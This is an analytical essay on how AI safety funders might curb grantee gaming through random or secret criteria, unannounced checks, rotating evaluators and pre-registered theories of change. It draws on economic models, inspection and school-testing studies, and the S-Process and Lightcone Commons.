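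Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of keeping criteria undisclosed to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which part the test would cover. They also describe how, when the magazine US News ranked American law schools using published weights, some schools raised their scores by admitting fewer full-time students, which lifted the median test score, or by creating jobs for their own graduates.

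### How a coin toss can spread effort

Ederer and colleagues model a worker with two tasks, but the worker could equally be a grantee. The funder sees how much the grantee produces on each task, which depends partly on luck, but can't see how hard it works. The grantee finds one task easier, and only the grantee knows which. A unit of effort on the other task is *λ* times as burdensome. The grantee dislikes risk, and the funder wants both tasks done.

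If the funder announces the same pay rate for both tasks, the grantee does only the easier one. The funder would have to pay *λ* times as much for the harder task to make the grantee willing to do both, but it doesn't know which task the grantee finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts does not help. A group that finds research easy will choose the contract that pays extra for research, which the funder meant for groups that find research hard, and will do only research. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts with fixed rates can get both types of grantee to work on both tasks.

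Now suppose the funder commits to tossing a coin after the work. It pays a rate *β* for the task that wins the toss and a lower rate, *k* × *β*, for the other. A grantee that did only one task would lose badly if the coin favoured the other, so it insures itself by doing some of each. As long as it does both, the gap between its effort on the easier task and on the harder one is

gap = ln[(*λ* − *k*)/(1 − *kλ*)] / [*rβ*(1 − *k*)]

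where *r* measures how much the grantee dislikes risk. If the losing task earns nothing, *k* is 0 and the gap is ln(*λ*)/(*rβ*), so doubling the grantee's aversion to risk halves the gap.

A simpler example shows what the funder gains and loses. A grantee has 10 days, and in a day it can produce two units of task A, perhaps published analysis, or one unit of task B, perhaps private advice to officials. If the funder pays for the total, the grantee spends every day on A and produces 20 units of A and none of B. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides afterwards which task the funder pays for, and that the grantee's utility is the logarithm of its pay, so that each extra pound matters less than the one before and getting nothing is a disaster. If it spends *a* days on A, its expected utility is

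½ ln(2*a*) + ½ ln(10 − *a*)

This is highest when *a* is 5. The grantee splits its time evenly and produces 10 units of A and 5 of B. Total output falls from 20 to 15, but the grantee no longer neglects B.

The funder has given up 10 units of A for 5 of B, so it gains only if a unit of B is worth more than two of A. It also has to compensate the grantee for the risk. This grantee values an even chance of being paid for 10 units or for 5 as much as certain payment for about 7.1. To leave the grantee as well off as before, the funder must raise the rate until its average bill is about 6% higher, while getting a quarter less output.

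A risk-neutral grantee, which cares only about its average pay, would still spend all 10 days on A, because an extra day on A still earns twice as much on average as an extra day on B. For such a grantee, drawing one metric at random creates the same incentives as averaging all of them with equal weights.

The funder could reduce the risk by paying something for the task that loses the toss, but this quickly undoes the effect. If the losing task earns a fifth of the full rate, the grantee in the example spends 7.8 days on A. At 27%, the grantee goes back to spending all 10 days on A.

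Ederer and colleagues identify several situations in which some published contract always does better than a coin toss. One is when the funder already knows which task the grantee finds easier, because it can then pay more for the other. Another is when the grantee is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, and a third is when the funder's desire for balance is weaker than the grantee's preference for one task. The coin toss does best when the grantee only slightly prefers one task and the funder can measure both precisely. The need for precise measurement is a problem for AI safety. Averaging several noisy metrics evens out some of the luck, but paying mainly for one exposes the grantee to all the luck in that metric.

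In another version of the model, the funder chooses between the two pay formulas after seeing the results, instead of tossing a coin. Grantees then balance their effort even more and bear less risk, because a funder that wants to save money will give less weight to whatever they did most of. But a grantmaker with a fixed budget does not have this motive, and may well give more weight to whatever impressed it, which would reward specialising.

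The model also covers only one form of gaming, neglecting a task that the grantee finds hard. A press officer who can raise every metric on the list helps the grantee just as much when the score is based on a randomly drawn metric as when it is an average of them all.

### Are AI safety groups risk-averse enough?

A group that would close without a particular grant has good reason to hedge. If the grantee in the example also has secure income from elsewhere, it has less reason to do so.

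| Secure income, as a share of the most this grant could pay | Days spent on A | Units of A | Units of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 12.5 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 0 |

A grantee that already has another grant of the same size would ignore the toss. A Manifund regrantor could therefore influence an independent researcher this way, but probably not an institute with a budget of several million dollars. Coefficient is better placed, because it gave most of the institutional money in 2025 and many groups presumably depend on it. But a bad result could close the groups most likely to respond to the toss.

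Gallo and Meyer tested random contracts in a laboratory. The contracts reduced both gaming and total effort, but on average they were more profitable for employers than predictable ones. This is encouraging because real people responded broadly as the theory predicts. However, an AI safety funder has no profits from which to judge, as an employer can, whether less gaming was worth the lost effort. People may also treat the risk of a smaller payment in a laboratory differently from the risk of losing their jobs.

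In the Kenyan phone experiment, disclosing the ordinary payment formula raised its error by 23%. This gives some support from outside the laboratory, but the experiment tested secrecy and did not use a random draw.

### Unannounced inspections

Hospital inspectors usually publish their standards but may hide the date of their visit, so evidence from inspections is more about secret timing than secret criteria. It still helps show whether people behave better all the time when they do not know when someone will check.

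The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, switched to unannounced visits in 2006. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, studied patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during a visit week, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the gap was 0.38 points.

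The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was larger than 99.5% of those the researchers obtained by shuffling the inspection dates. Infections and the other safety measures they examined did not change significantly. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested that clinicians were more vigilant while inspectors were watching.

Mortality fell during the unannounced visits, so the visits evidently did not keep hospitals at their best all year. They may still have made ordinary weeks better than announced visits would have, but the study had no announced visits for comparison.

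Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and expected the inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors came to the unannounced group about three months early.

The inspectors made 16,202 usable assessments against 113 indicators. If hospitals temporarily improved for announced visits, those visited without notice should have done worse. They were only 0.6 percentage points less likely to meet an indicator consistently, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points less likely to 1.3 points more likely. This rules out the 5-point difference that the researchers designed the trial to detect.

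However, the hospitals had very little at stake. They knew that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, so those expecting a visit had no formal reason to prepare. If they didn't prepare, announced and surprise visits would have produced similar results. The trial is therefore weak evidence about grants that decide whether a group survives.

Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier Australian pilot indicating that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice. Australia made short-notice assessments compulsory for all hospitals after a further trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. Short notice can mean 48 hours.

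American nursing homes have more to lose from a bad inspection. Their inspections are unannounced but come roughly once a year, so managers can guess when the next one is due. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that homes reduce their efforts after an inspection and increase them as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. The economists used these results to model how homes respond to different schedules, and they estimate that unpredictable timing would raise effort by as much as 10% more inspections would. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2026) puts the corresponding estimate of lives saved at about 92 a year. Nobody has observed these gains, which come from the model rather than a trial of random timing.

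*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, another working paper on nursing homes, also finds that nearly all the improvements vanish as soon as an inspection ends. Yet the ratings predict which homes are better. This fits the score model, in which inflation common to everyone leaves the order unchanged. A funder that only needs to rank its applicants may therefore be harmed less by window-dressing than one that must decide whether a grantee's work is good enough to continue.

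If a funder collects reports every January, grantees can prepare for them, as they could for an inspection on a predictable schedule. The funder could instead pick a month without warning and ask for a list of that month's meetings. Auditing randomly chosen grants relies on the same principle.

### Insiders and outsiders

Secret criteria can make a ranking worse if some applicants find them out. Suppose those who do inflate their scores by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the rest cannot inflate theirs at all. Quality again has a standard deviation of 1, and it is independent of both who knows the criteria and how much they inflate their scores.

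| Share of grantees who know the criteria | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.63 |
| All | 0.71 |

In this example, secrecy helps only if fewer than a quarter of grantees know the criteria. Once more than a quarter know, the funder would do better to tell everyone, because the average inflation would then cancel out. The threshold depends on how much those who know inflate their scores. If they inflate them by 3 on average, the threshold falls to one in nine, but if they inflate them by only 1, secrecy never makes the ranking worse.

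Nobody knows what share of AI safety applicants could describe a given funder's real criteria, but it may be large. Manifund's *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust* describes a field that began small and socially interwoven, with a great deal of mutual trust. In a discussion of a fellowship for new grantmakers, one speaker said that funders keep much of their thinking in private documents, partly because they do not want journalists combing through it, but would happily share it with someone three weeks into the fellowship. A fellow's friends are likely to learn more about what funders want than a policy expert who has never met a grantmaker.

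### The dispute over missing rubrics

In June 2025, the director of a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money published a long complaint about AI safety grantmaking. The director's main charge was that the major funders applied no formal criteria to most applications for AI governance work. The director had sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders and received several corrections, but thought none of them changed the main point.

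Much of the evidence came from the group's own rejections. Coefficient doubted the group's political aptitude and judged that funding it would not make enough difference to clear an especially high bar, but did not explain how it had assessed either. It had published six considerations, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them holistically. Longview wrote that it had more promising options. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that relies heavily on part-time evaluators, scored applications from −5 to +5 without stating what earned a point. One evaluator in the S-Process admitted to relying mainly on the opinions of people in Washington.

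The director had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew in advance, for example, that they could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. The advocacy group had no such guidance on how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills its funders expected for $2 million. The director wrote that if the group had known those expectations in 2023, it might have turned down the money or changed its plans.

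One grantmaker replied that publishing targets would invite abuse, because a group scored on its meetings with Congress could book hundreds with irrelevant staff. An evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria and said that the fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another grantmaker had once suggested comparing grants by how much risk they removed per dollar, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. In the discussion that followed, one participant pointed out that few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, which limits how much funders can explain.

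The complaint came from a disappointed applicant, and a rejection letter may leave out much of what the evaluators considered. But the replies mostly defended the absence of formal criteria rather than denying it. Some funders do say what they look for, but in terms too general for applicants to work out their scores. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, for instance, lists a clear theory of change and a track record, though the fund will also support projects with a vaguer case if they seem good enough.

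The director compared grant rubrics to food safety checklists when discussing gaming. Nobody minds if restaurants wash their dishes because an inspector will look. This is a good argument for publishing any criterion that a grantee can meet only by doing something valuable. A clean bed in a shelter is close to what the funder wants, but a meeting with a congressional aide is much further from the goal of a safer world. The director proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well, and adding factors until the total score approximates the goal. But someone must still judge that quality, and extra factors help little if the same contacts raise the score on all of them.

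The director also argued that without written criteria, evaluators drift towards whatever feels familiar, such as research if they used to be researchers. A funder can address this with a private rubric, which would make evaluators compare applicants on the same points without revealing the criteria to applicants. The funder could give a dated copy to someone independent before the round and publish it with the scores afterwards, so that outsiders could check for bias. The director calculated that about half a percent of what Coefficient gives for AI governance would provide at least $600,000 a year for designing and explaining rubrics, enough to pay a couple of full-time employees.

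Judging grantees on unstated criteria also loses most of the benefit that Ederer and colleagues found in uncertainty. A grantee in their model spreads its effort because it knows which two tasks might count. A group that has no idea what might count cannot hedge this way, and its safest strategy may be to imitate the groups that were funded last year.

### How secret criteria leak

Manheim warns that secret criteria become easier to infer with every decision. If applicants compare notes on 100 decisions, any criterion that correlates with success at more than about 0.2 will be statistically significant by the usual standards. Coefficient alone made more than 200 public AI safety grants in 2025. Rejections are mostly private, so people with many friends who have applied are best able to make the comparison.

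Feedback speeds this up. The director found Coefficient's letter uselessly vague, but it did reveal that the group's lobbying record had counted against it. A more helpful letter would have given away more, to the group and to anyone else who saw it, because a funder cannot tell grantees how to improve without revealing what it rewards. Manheim therefore sees more use for secrecy when the aim is to measure people without motivating them, especially if they never need to see the results. He adds that participants may get the people who run the system to cheat, for example by leaking the metric.

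Using AI to screen applications could make secret criteria much easier to learn. An applicant normally gets one verdict per round, perhaps months after applying. But if the funder screens proposals with a commercially available language model, an applicant can use the same model to score a draft, revise it and try again dozens of times in an evening. The applicant would not know the funder's exact instructions but could still learn which structure, tone and claims tend to score well. Even a different model might be a useful guide, because large models from different companies often make the same mistakes. This would resemble the reward-model experiments, in which a language model's scores kept rising while its answers got worse.

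AI screening might also narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders, since anyone can pay for access to a commercial model. But some applicants would tune their drafts more than others, which would still distort the ranking. A funder can limit this distortion by using models to check facts or sort proposals by topic, and leaving the funding decisions to people.

A random draw avoids most of these leaks. The funder can publish the list, the method and every past result without revealing what the next draw will select, and insiders know no more about it than anyone else. Grantees can also get full feedback on everything the funder measured. Evaluators save time too, since checking two randomly chosen indicators out of six for each of Coefficient's 226 grants would take one person about 11 weeks, compared with 34 weeks for all six.

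Its main drawback is still the risk to grantees. A funder could protect small groups by guaranteeing part of the grant and awarding the rest by the draw, but that weakens the incentive. In the coin-toss example, guaranteeing half the maximum payment would halve the grantee's output on the neglected task, from 5 units to 2.5.

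## Changing the criteria and the evaluators between rounds

Rotation means changing the criteria, or the people who apply them, from one funding round to the next. Unlike secrecy, it lets the funder publish each round's rules in full. Suppose a funder counts citations in government reports one year and the next year asks officials which groups gave them useful advice. Even if everyone knows both rules, a group that spent the first year learning how to get cited has little advantage in the second.

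### When rotation deters gaming

Rotation works best against gaming that is expensive to learn. Suppose a group must spend $60,000 of staff time to learn how to game a funder's criteria, and gaming them brings in an extra $25,000 a round. If the criteria never change, the group recovers its costs in the third round and is $65,000 ahead after five. If they change every round, it loses $35,000 each time it tries. Changing them every second round would also make gaming unprofitable, since two rounds bring in only $50,000.

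However, some skills raise a score under almost any criteria, such as writing good proposals and knowing the right people. Let *s* be the share of the variance in gaming capacity that comes from these general skills, and suppose the rest comes from independent skills specific to one set of criteria. If grantees can use only a quarter of their specific capacity in the first round after a change, then at stakes of 1

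correlation of score with quality = 1/√(1 + *s* + (1 − *s*)/16)

| Share of gaming capacity that is general (*s*) | Same criteria every round | New criteria every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Rotation can also make a ranking worse if some grantees adapt faster than others. Suppose every grantee has learned to inflate its score by 2 under the old criteria. The scores still rank grantees perfectly by quality, because they have all risen by the same amount. The funder then changes the criteria, and only half the grantees adapt before the deadline. If adapting is unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality falls from 1.00 to 0.71. The half that adapts will probably include most of the organisations with fundraising staff.

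A funder should therefore announce new criteria either too late for any applicant to adapt or early enough for all of them to do so. If it judges finished work and announces the criteria at the application deadline, applicants can change only how they describe that work.

### What happened when schools changed their tests

The best measurements of this effect come from American schools. In the 1980s, many districts used the same commercial test for years and came under pressure to raise their scores. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and three colleagues reported that when one large urban district switched to a new test, its average third-grade mathematics results fell by about half a school year. By the new test's fourth year, results were back to roughly the old level.

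The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes. Pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when the district last used it. A harder new test could explain the first drop, but not the second, because both groups of pupils took the same old test. The most likely explanation is that teachers had prepared pupils for whichever test counted at the time.

Koretz and Sheila Barron found a similar gap in Kentucky, where the state rewarded schools for improving on its own test. Between 1992 and 1996, pupils' mathematics gains on that test were roughly four times their gains on a national assessment that had no consequences for schools.

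New questions may not prevent gaming if the content stays predictable. Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak reported in 2014 that pupils in three states did better on the parts of the curriculum that earlier tests had covered most often. A funder that changes the wording of its application form but keeps asking for the same evidence would probably have the same problem.

These studies are good evidence that scores can become inflated under a familiar measure and that changing the measure can expose the inflation. They are weaker evidence that rotation would help a funder choose better grantees. The 1991 study compared average scores, so it does not show whether the new test ranked schools more accurately. Scores recovered by the fourth year, which suggests that a single change would not deter gaming for long.

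A funder could copy the researchers' check by continuing to collect a metric after dropping it from the evaluation. If a group's press coverage halves in the two years after its funder stops rewarding coverage, while officials still rate its advice as highly as before, much of the earlier coverage was probably for the funder's benefit.

### Paying by rank so that the test can change

School authorities want to compare one year's results with the next, which gives them a reason to keep tests similar. In *Pay for Percentile* (2012), the economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed giving up that comparison when setting teachers' pay. Their scheme compares each pupil with others who started the year at a similar level, and bases the teacher's bonus on how many of them the pupil outscores at the end. A pupil who beats 60 out of 100 earns the teacher the same amount whether the test was easy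 or hard. Because only the order matters, the authority can change the questions and the format every year, which makes coaching for a particular test much less useful. It can track overall progress with a separate test that has no effect on pay.

Trials of the payment rule have had mixed results. In rural China, Prashant Loyalka and colleagues found that it raised mathematics scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. In Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti and colleagues found that a simpler scheme, which paid for pupils who reached set levels, did at least as well. Neither team tested whether changing the format each year reduces coaching, which is the part of the proposal that matters for gaming.

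A funder could similarly rank small policy groups against one another each year, using different criteria each time. Scores from different years would not need to be comparable. But ranking gives groups less reason to help their rivals, which could do real harm in a field where organisations share drafts, staff and contacts.

### How the S-Process works

The closest thing to rotation in AI safety is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process ("Simulation Process"). The fund tells applicants that its evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, change each round and that it often changes the process too. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine evaluators and says that three others chose to remain anonymous. Six worked in the Main Track, three in a track specialising in fairness, and three in a track specialising in freedom. Grants recommended in that round totalled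 $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Each evaluator draws a curve for each application, showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant has already received. The simplest curve is a straight line. It starts at a value *v* for the first dollar and reaches zero at *L*, the most the applicant could usefully spend. In a simulation with a single evaluator, the software gives each successive dollar to the application where it is worth most. When the money runs out, the next dollar has the same value *c* for every application that received anything, so each of these gets

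grant = *L* × (1 − *c*/*v*)

Suppose an evaluator has $300,000 and considers two groups equally good, but thinks one could use $400,000 and the other only $200,000. The first gets $200,000 and the second $100,000. An applicant that persuades the evaluator it could use twice as much money will therefore get a larger grant, even if its work is no better.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains that when there are several evaluators, the algorithm lets them take turns allocating money. The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, draws a similar curve for each evaluator to show how much he values deferring to them. For example, suppose he values the first dollar given through Alice at 10 and through Bob at 5, and both values fall steadily to zero at $10 million. Alice directs all of the first $5 million. If he gives $8 million in total, Alice directs $6 million and Bob $2 million. He can redraw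 these curves after hearing the evaluators argue, so neither they nor the applicants know in advance how much money each evaluator will direct.

Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that uses a version of the S-Process, splits the cost of a project between its supporters in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose a funder giving $3 million wants a project to have $100,000, and another giving $1 million wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 three to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000, so each contributes $75,000. But if the larger funder pretends to have no interest, it saves its $75,000, and the project may still get the full $150,000 from the smaller funder. Funders and evaluators can therefore game the S-Process, just as applicants can.

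### What the process rewards in applicants

An evaluator from the 2021 round, which distributed $9.6 million, later published ten pieces of advice for applicants who wanted money. The evaluator was describing what worked, not how applicants ought to behave:

1. Apply, even with a low-effort application.
2. Ask for a lot of money.
3. Have a credible story about how you would spend it.
4. Describe your impact in a form evaluators recognise, within a cause they already accept.
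5. Show that you are competent enough to carry out your plans.
6. Show that you share the funders' aims.
7. Get to know insiders, but not so well that an evaluator has to withdraw from your case.
8. Avoid obvious risks of doing harm.
9. Avoid associations that make people uncomfortable.
10. Don't get caught lying.

Some of these are reasonable things to reward, since a funder should prefer competent groups that do no harm. But the advice to ask for a lot follows from the curves, and the advice about insiders follows from evaluators not having time to investigate most applicants for long, which led them to rely on existing impressions of people and organisations. According to the same account, some groups got six- or seven-figure grants through decisions based on remarkably little.

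None of the ten pieces of advice in the 2021 list depends on a particular evaluator's tastes, so most of them would still be useful if every evaluator were replaced. The curves would still reward large requests, and new evaluators from the same field would have many of the same impressions. The list is only one person's account, but it suggests that a large share of gaming capacity under the S-Process is general in the model's sense.

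The supply of money may have changed which advice matters most. In 2021, the evaluators had more money than they could find good uses for, so an applicant mostly needed to convince one of them that funding it was better than doing nothing. By 2026, one of the same evaluators saw far more good projects than the round could pay for. Evaluators then have to compare applicants more closely, so a request that looks padded may hurt an applicant more than it helps.

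The evaluator also wrote in 2026, after four rounds, that participants were unusually good at coordinating against gaming and shut out anyone who tried it. That may well be true, but participants can only shut out the gaming they notice, and the evaluator was about to take a paid evaluator role at Lightcone Commons, so this is not independent evidence. Four rounds is also a long time for one person to serve in a process whose evaluators are supposed to change.

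Nobody appears to have measured gaming under the S-Process. The fund could randomly assign half of one round's applications to returning evaluators and half to new ones, then ask outsiders two years later what the funded projects achieved. It would also need to fund a few projects that the evaluators rejected, because otherwise the comparison would cover only applicants that had already impressed an evaluator.

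### How much depends on who the evaluators are

The choice of evaluators made a large difference to individual Survival and Flourishing Fund grants in 2025. PIBBSS, which supports AI safety researchers, was recommended for $1,014,000, $1,002,000 of it by the Freedom Track's evaluators and $12,000 by the Main Track's. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, got $754,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the other two tracks. Of the fund's 88 listed recommendations, 28 included no money from the Main Track's evaluators.

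These figures overstate the disagreement somewhat, because evaluators don't need to fund a project that others have already funded. Still, an applicant that tailored its proposal to one panel could easily have ended up depending on another. Rotation should discourage gaming in this way, but it also makes honest applicants' income less predictable.

Rotation also means more people know the process from the inside, and some of them work for applicants. Two of the 2025 Main Track evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1,607,000 in the same round. All but $46,000 came from the Freedom Track, as one would expect if both men stayed out of decisions about their own employer. Another 2025 evaluator, Zvi Mowshowitz, has a policy group, Balsa Research, that also depends on donations. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa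 Research, 2026) sets a target of $650,000 for the group's next fundraising season. Conflict-of-interest rules can keep evaluators out of particular decisions, but the evaluators will still know what persuades a panel.

Changes to the process can favour applicants that adapt quickly. In 2025, the fund introduced matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The algorithm gave a boost to applicants that accepted part of their funding this way. An applicant that understood the new option could improve its chances without improving its work, although the outside money it had to raise may have been a real benefit.

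### The 2026 complaint and the reply

*SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by an evaluator in the 2026 round, argues that the fund's version of the S-Process falls well short of what the method could achieve. The fund had told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. One task was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and rate each from 0 to 4, which allowed about 20 seconds for each. The evaluator read no application in full, and colleagues often worked from AI-generated summaries.

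The curves did not always match what evaluators believed. One experienced evaluator drew every curve so that money beyond $1.7 million had no value to any applicant, then changed some after the author objected. Another person from the round, who thought this story might be about them, replied that the limit made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the post.

Applicants waited five months from the deadline to a decision, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. The author guessed that the fund's grants still achieved over half of what a better system could with the same budget. The author also credits the process with keeping power with the funders.

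The organisers replied that the round had about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025. They had asked evaluators to skim all of them but to form opinions on only 50, the same number as the year before. Evaluators had divided the applications among themselves for closer study. Trusted individuals had also approved more than $8 million in quick "speculation grants" in April and May for groups that could not wait. The organisers accepted that the software had faults, but defended the long application form, saying that a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals.

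The reply addresses some of the complaints about workload, but 50 opinions in 30 hours still leaves at most 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings. Evaluators with so little time have to rely on reputations and summaries, which change much less from year to year than the panel does. New evaluators may rely on them even more than experienced ones.

New evaluators may also miss broken promises. Suppose a group wins a grant by promising to train 40 researchers but trains only 10. If the next panel doesn't know about the promise, the group can make it again. Evaluators who had stayed on would be more likely to remember, so rotating evaluators without keeping good records can encourage the exaggeration that rotation is meant to prevent.

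### What Lightcone Commons changes

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and helped develop the S-Process software, opened Lightcone Commons to applications in 2026. It plans a round every three months instead of one a year. Applicants fill in four required sections and can edit them after submitting. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise and need not attend meetings or use a set rubric. Matching pledges no longer get special treatment, so evaluators weigh them like any other evidence.

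Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, with 3% going to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. An evaluator who directs $2 million therefore earns $40,000. This should lead to more careful work than underpaying evaluators for 30 hours, but it also gives them a reason to game the system. Their income depends on impressing funders, who see their written reasoning and debates long before anyone knows how the grants turned out. An evaluator might recommend projects that funders already like, or argue persuasively for weak ones.

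Lightcone Commons relies less on rotation than the older fund does. It wants evaluators to stay for many rounds and plans to show them earlier comments about returning applicants, which should make broken promises easier to spot. But applicants will also have more time to learn what each evaluator likes, with four sets of decisions a year to study. The main change between rounds will be the money behind each evaluator, because funders can join, leave or switch their support at any time.

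The platform expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to announce the grants by 22 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round. Applicants in the first round had no earlier decisions to learn from, so its results cannot show how well the design resists gaming over time. Applicants will first have earlier decisions to learn from in the second round, which is due to finish in January 2027.

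### What rotation costs

Replacing evaluators takes time, which the field has little of. Lightcone Commons estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation, plus 20 to 30 hours per round. At 45 hours each, preparing six new evaluators to replace a whole panel takes 270 hours, while preparing two takes 90. With two replacements a round, each evaluator would serve for three rounds, and most of the panel would remember the previous round. A funder that plans to audit its grants years later has even more reason to keep some of its staff.

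Rotating criteria and evaluators makes funding harder for grantees to predict. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.33 million. Evaluators in its Freedom Track directed $13.99 million of this, rather than the planned $2 million to $4 million, while those in the Fairness Track directed slightly less than planned. An applicant could not have predicted this from its own record, and the fund warns that past support does not guarantee more. A small group may be unable to hire anyone until it knows the result.

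Scores from different years also stop being comparable. If a group gets $300,000 one year and $100,000 the next, its work may have got worse, or the panel, the budget or the competition may have changed. Test designers handle this by repeating some questions from year to year, but teachers can then coach students on those questions. A funder can instead ask each new panel to re-score ten of the previous year's applications without seeing the old scores. Applicants wrote those proposals a year earlier, so they could not have tailored them to the new panel. At 36 minutes per application, the re-scoring would take each evaluator six hours.

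## Fixing a theory of change in advance

Besides rotating what it judges grantees on, a funder can hold each grantee to predictions the grantee wrote down before receiving any money. Most applications contain a theory of change, but it is often only a sentence or two that no result could contradict. For example, a group that promises to "inform policymakers, leading to better regulation" can claim success whatever happens.

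A pre-registered theory of change lists each step between the grantee's activities and the result it seeks. For each step, it gives an observable sign that the step has happened, a date by which the sign should appear, the probability that it will, and a result that would count against the theory. The funder and the grantee each keep a dated copy.

### An example for an AI policy group

Suppose a five-person group wants developers of the most capable AI models to report serious safety incidents to a regulator. In January 2027, it might agree with its funder on the plan below. Each probability assumes the previous step has happened.

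| Step | Observable sign | Date | Probability | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group drafts usable rules | Two outside lawyers confirm that the text could go into a bill | June 2027 | 95% | The lawyers think no regulator could enforce the rules |
| Legislators adopt the draft | A bill contains the group's definition of a serious incident | December 2027 | 40% | The bill's drafters read the text and choose another approach |
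| The rules become law | The final law contains the duty to report | December 2028 | 30% | The law passes without the duty |
| Companies comply | Three companies report incidents that were not already public | December 2029 | 70% | Companies report only what newspapers have covered |
| Reports change behaviour | A company or regulator changes a safety practice and cites a report | December 2030 | 50% | A year of reports leads to no documented change |

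Multiplying the probabilities gives the whole chain about a 4% chance of holding. The grant may still be worth making, but the funder now knows that it is unlikely to succeed.

The plan also helps the funder interpret a failure. If the group never finishes its draft, it has failed to do its job and the theory remains untested. If the law passes and companies file reports but nobody changes anything, the group has done what it promised and its theory was wrong. The funder should then hesitate before supporting work on a similar law elsewhere.

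Even the last step is only a proxy for reduced risk.

### Two tricks that a dated plan blocks

A grantee that tries many things can report the ones that worked and omit the rest. Suppose a group works on eight bills, each with an independent 20% chance of passing. There is an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸) that at least one passes, so the group will probably have a success to report. A donor who hears only about that bill might think the group usually wins. If the group lists all eight bills and their odds in its plan beforehand, the donor will probably see one or two successes out of eight, about as many as the group predicted.

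A grantee can reinterpret its goals after seeing its results. If its bill fails, it can say the campaign was really about raising awareness, or if a much weaker bill passes, it can say that bill was the goal all along. Its staff may sincerely believe this, since people's memories of what they expected tend to shift towards what happened. With a dated plan, the group can still argue that raising awareness was valuable, but the funder can see that this is a new claim.

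However, a plan doesn't stop a grantee from choosing easy targets. The grantee also knows exactly which results to inflate and, as in the two-task problem, which work it can neglect.

### A climate group's plan

The adviser who described the 20 policy recommendations proposed a simple version of this method in the same August 2026 post. The funder and grantee agree in writing on a handful of indicators before the funder pays any money, and the grantee assigns a probability to each. They score the indicators once a year and include the failures.

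The adviser's firm, which offers this service to donors, worked with a climate advocacy group in 2025 to write the following plan for the group's work in the US Congress and federal agencies.

| Target | Probability |
|---|---|
| Protect the credit subsidy of the Department of Energy's loan office and defend other department funding | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029, with workable limits on foreign involvement | 60% |
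| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a reworked carbon border charge in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Win "meaningful" changes to regulation through an Energy Act in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| The same in 2029 instead | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan permitting bill in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
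| If that fails, lay the groundwork for a later bill, provided Democrats control the House | 75% |

Most of the group's targets are decisions by other people that anyone can look up, rather than activities such as holding 50 meetings with lawmakers, which the group could arrange whether or not they achieved anything. The probabilities also make it harder to oversell. According to the adviser, fundraisers often show donors a list of impressive milestones, and donors can soon learn which to take seriously by asking the programme staff how likely each one is. If a grantee gives most of its targets a 95% chance, the adviser checks whether they are worth achieving.

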